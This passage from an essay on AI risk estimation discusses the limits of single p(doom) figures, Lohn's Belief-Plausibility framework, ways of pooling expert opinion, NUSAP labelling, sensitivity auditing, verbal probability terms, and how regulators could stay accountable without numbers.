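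Better rules about cheating wouldn't remove all the doubt. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the longest available tasks take humans only about 30 hours, and there is no reason to assume that the pattern among those tasks would hold for longer ones. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are therefore well beyond the length of any task used to test the scale.

### Belief, Plausibility and the unseen sides of a die

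METR could at least show how its estimate changed with the scoring rule, but a single p(doom) doesn't show how much evidence its author has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks ignorance accounts for much more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe than randomness does, and that a probability alone expresses it poorly.

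Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be either. She can give three different answers about the next roll:

- One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- One in three of the sides she has seen has a star, so she might estimate the probability of a star at 1/3.
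- Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that might, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides she hasn't seen. If she turned the die over and saw them, all three answers would be the same number.

An expert on AI could give her view as three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N) and her ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting N from 1. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C ÷ (C + N). Two very different triplets can then give the same probability:

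| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. If a policymaker trusts her, more research into the size of the risk would waste money. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, so the next discovery could completely change her estimate of 25 per cent. A policymaker who hears only "25 per cent" from both experts can't tell which situation she is in.

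The match depends on Lohn's rule, which in effect assumes that the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen. If the second expert instead split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would put the probability at 0.499. Lohn's rule also gives odd results when the evidence is one-sided. An expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.25, 0, 0.75], would have to call catastrophe certain. But the two experts in the table differ in Belief and Plausibility whichever rule one uses.

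Lohn applies this to the "concerned" and "skeptical" groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together, whose probabilities he puts at 25 and 0.1 per cent. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts this is the case, since each group gave its own positive reasons, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

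Combining experts' estimates is harder. If one expert says 15 per cent and another says 20 per cent, an analyst has to guess what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 per cent.

| What the analyst does | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the rest as ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Treats the rest as certainty of no catastrophe, and removes the conflict by rescaling (Dempster's rule) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
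| Treats the rest as certainty of no catastrophe, and counts the conflict as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the top row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it adds up, and the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 0.32. This makes sense only if their evidence is independent. If both have read the same papers, the analyst would be counting the papers twice. Lohn has another rule for that case, logarithmic pooling, which would give a Belief of about 0.17.

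The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. Lohn calls the variety of rules an important shortcoming. He also thinks policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' statements about the strength of the evidence as of their probabilities. Plausibility has a further weakness as a guide to action, since a danger that nobody had studied would score 1.

His practical advice is more modest than his mathematics. He suggests that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. They could learn a good deal from the answers without combining them.

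### Labelling a number and questioning its maker

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, the philosopher who reviewed Porter's book, had tackled a similar problem in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They wanted scientists to attach four further pieces of information to any number meant for policy, using a notation called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree). The table applies NUSAP to the median from AI Impacts' latest survey.

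| Part | AI Impacts' median |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 10 |
| Unit | Per cent probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline |
| Spread | About a quarter of answers at 1 per cent or less, and about a quarter at 25 per cent or more |
| Assessment | Low reliability: about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the wording of the question may matter |
| Pedigree | Informed guesses, in a field divided between competing schools |

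Pedigree describes how people produced a number and its standing among experts. Funtowicz and Ravetz score it from 0 to 4 on several scales. For data, experimental results score 4 and educated guesses score 1. An unemployment rate and a p(doom) might both be "10 per cent", but their pedigrees would show that they are different kinds of number.

Somebody still has to judge the assessment and the pedigree, and that person may be biased too. The labels are also easy to lose, since newspapers that dropped the date from Hubinger's estimate are unlikely to print a pedigree score.

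The statistician Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed *sensitivity auditing* for mathematical models that governments use. An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and recalculates the result, for instance by raising or lowering the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises by ten percentage points. An audit also examines why somebody built the model, which assumptions went unstated, whether anyone exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and whether the calculation answers the right question.

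An auditor of Carlsmith's estimate might ask why he stopped at 2070 and left out misuse by humans. He disclosed both limits and called his figure unstable, so he could answer fairly well. A politician who cited his 5 per cent for or against a law would have more to explain. The auditor might ask whether a legislator deciding about one company's next model needs the probability of all power-seeking catastrophes by 2070, or an estimate of what that model would change.

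### Saying "likely" instead

Experts who can't defend a percentage could describe the danger in words, but people read such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ran from about 20 per cent to about 80.

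Expressing forecasts in words also loses information that good forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the IARPA-sponsored tournament and rounded them into broad categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future.

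Replacing a probability with a word loses little accuracy on any one question. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for anything from 55 to 80 per cent. If an event's true probability is 62 per cent and a forecaster rounds it to the middle of that band, 67.5 per cent, her expected Brier penalty rises by 0.055², or about 0.003. The difference is noticeable only over a great many forecasts, but an agency that makes thousands of them would be giving up accuracy without gaining anything in return.

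The same agencies' scale works badly for catastrophes. It uses "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 per cent, so an official could correctly call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction "very unlikely", and most readers would stop worrying. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is below the scale, which starts at 1 per cent.

Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues note that a model might predict a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks, which reviewers could compare with later losses. Almost any increase would fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

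These are good reasons to prefer numbers when forecasting hacking, elections and wars. They apply much less to AI extinction, because Friedman and colleagues studied questions whose answers they could check. Their results show that forecasters of world politics often know more than a word such as "likely" can convey, but nobody has shown this for forecasters of extinction. If an expert who says 10 per cent could as easily have said 3 or 30, rounding her answer would only make it look less precise.

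Even a very large study might miss the differences that matter here. Rounding a true probability of 0.4 per cent up to 3 per cent adds only about 0.0007 to the expected Brier penalty, but it makes the danger look more than seven times as likely.

### Who would decide without the numbers?

Doing without numbers could also make officials less accountable. Porter gives the example of a researcher whose treatment has failed in a trial. Without strict statistical rules, she might say afterwards that she should have excluded the patients who lost their jobs or had unhappy love affairs. An official who could approve any AI model whose risk seemed "acceptable" would have as much room to make excuses for a company she favoured. Porter shows how people corrupted the asylum statistics, but he thinks it would be rash to call such attempts to control corruption fruitless.

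This is a strong argument for keeping numbers that limit what officials and companies can do, such as California's threshold for training operations, but a much weaker one for keeping a p(doom). An expert who says "10 per cent" is already using her discretion, so replacing the number with "a serious danger, for these reasons" would not remove any constraint on her. She might even have to explain more, because she would have only her reasons to offer.

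Officials can still be scrutinised when they decide without a probability. A criminal court convicts people "beyond reasonable doubt" without putting a figure on the doubt, but it hears evidence in public, lets the defence question witnesses and allows appeals. An AI regulator could similarly publish the evidence about a model, let critics question the company's experts and give written reasons that a court could review. The railroads that questioned the Corps of Engineers about its figures could also have questioned a judgement expressed in words.

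Such hearings would be slow, and they would work only if the critics could see the evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors often can't get details of how a company trained or tested its model. Without that access, outsiders would have to trust the company's assessment, whether it was a percentage or a written explanation.
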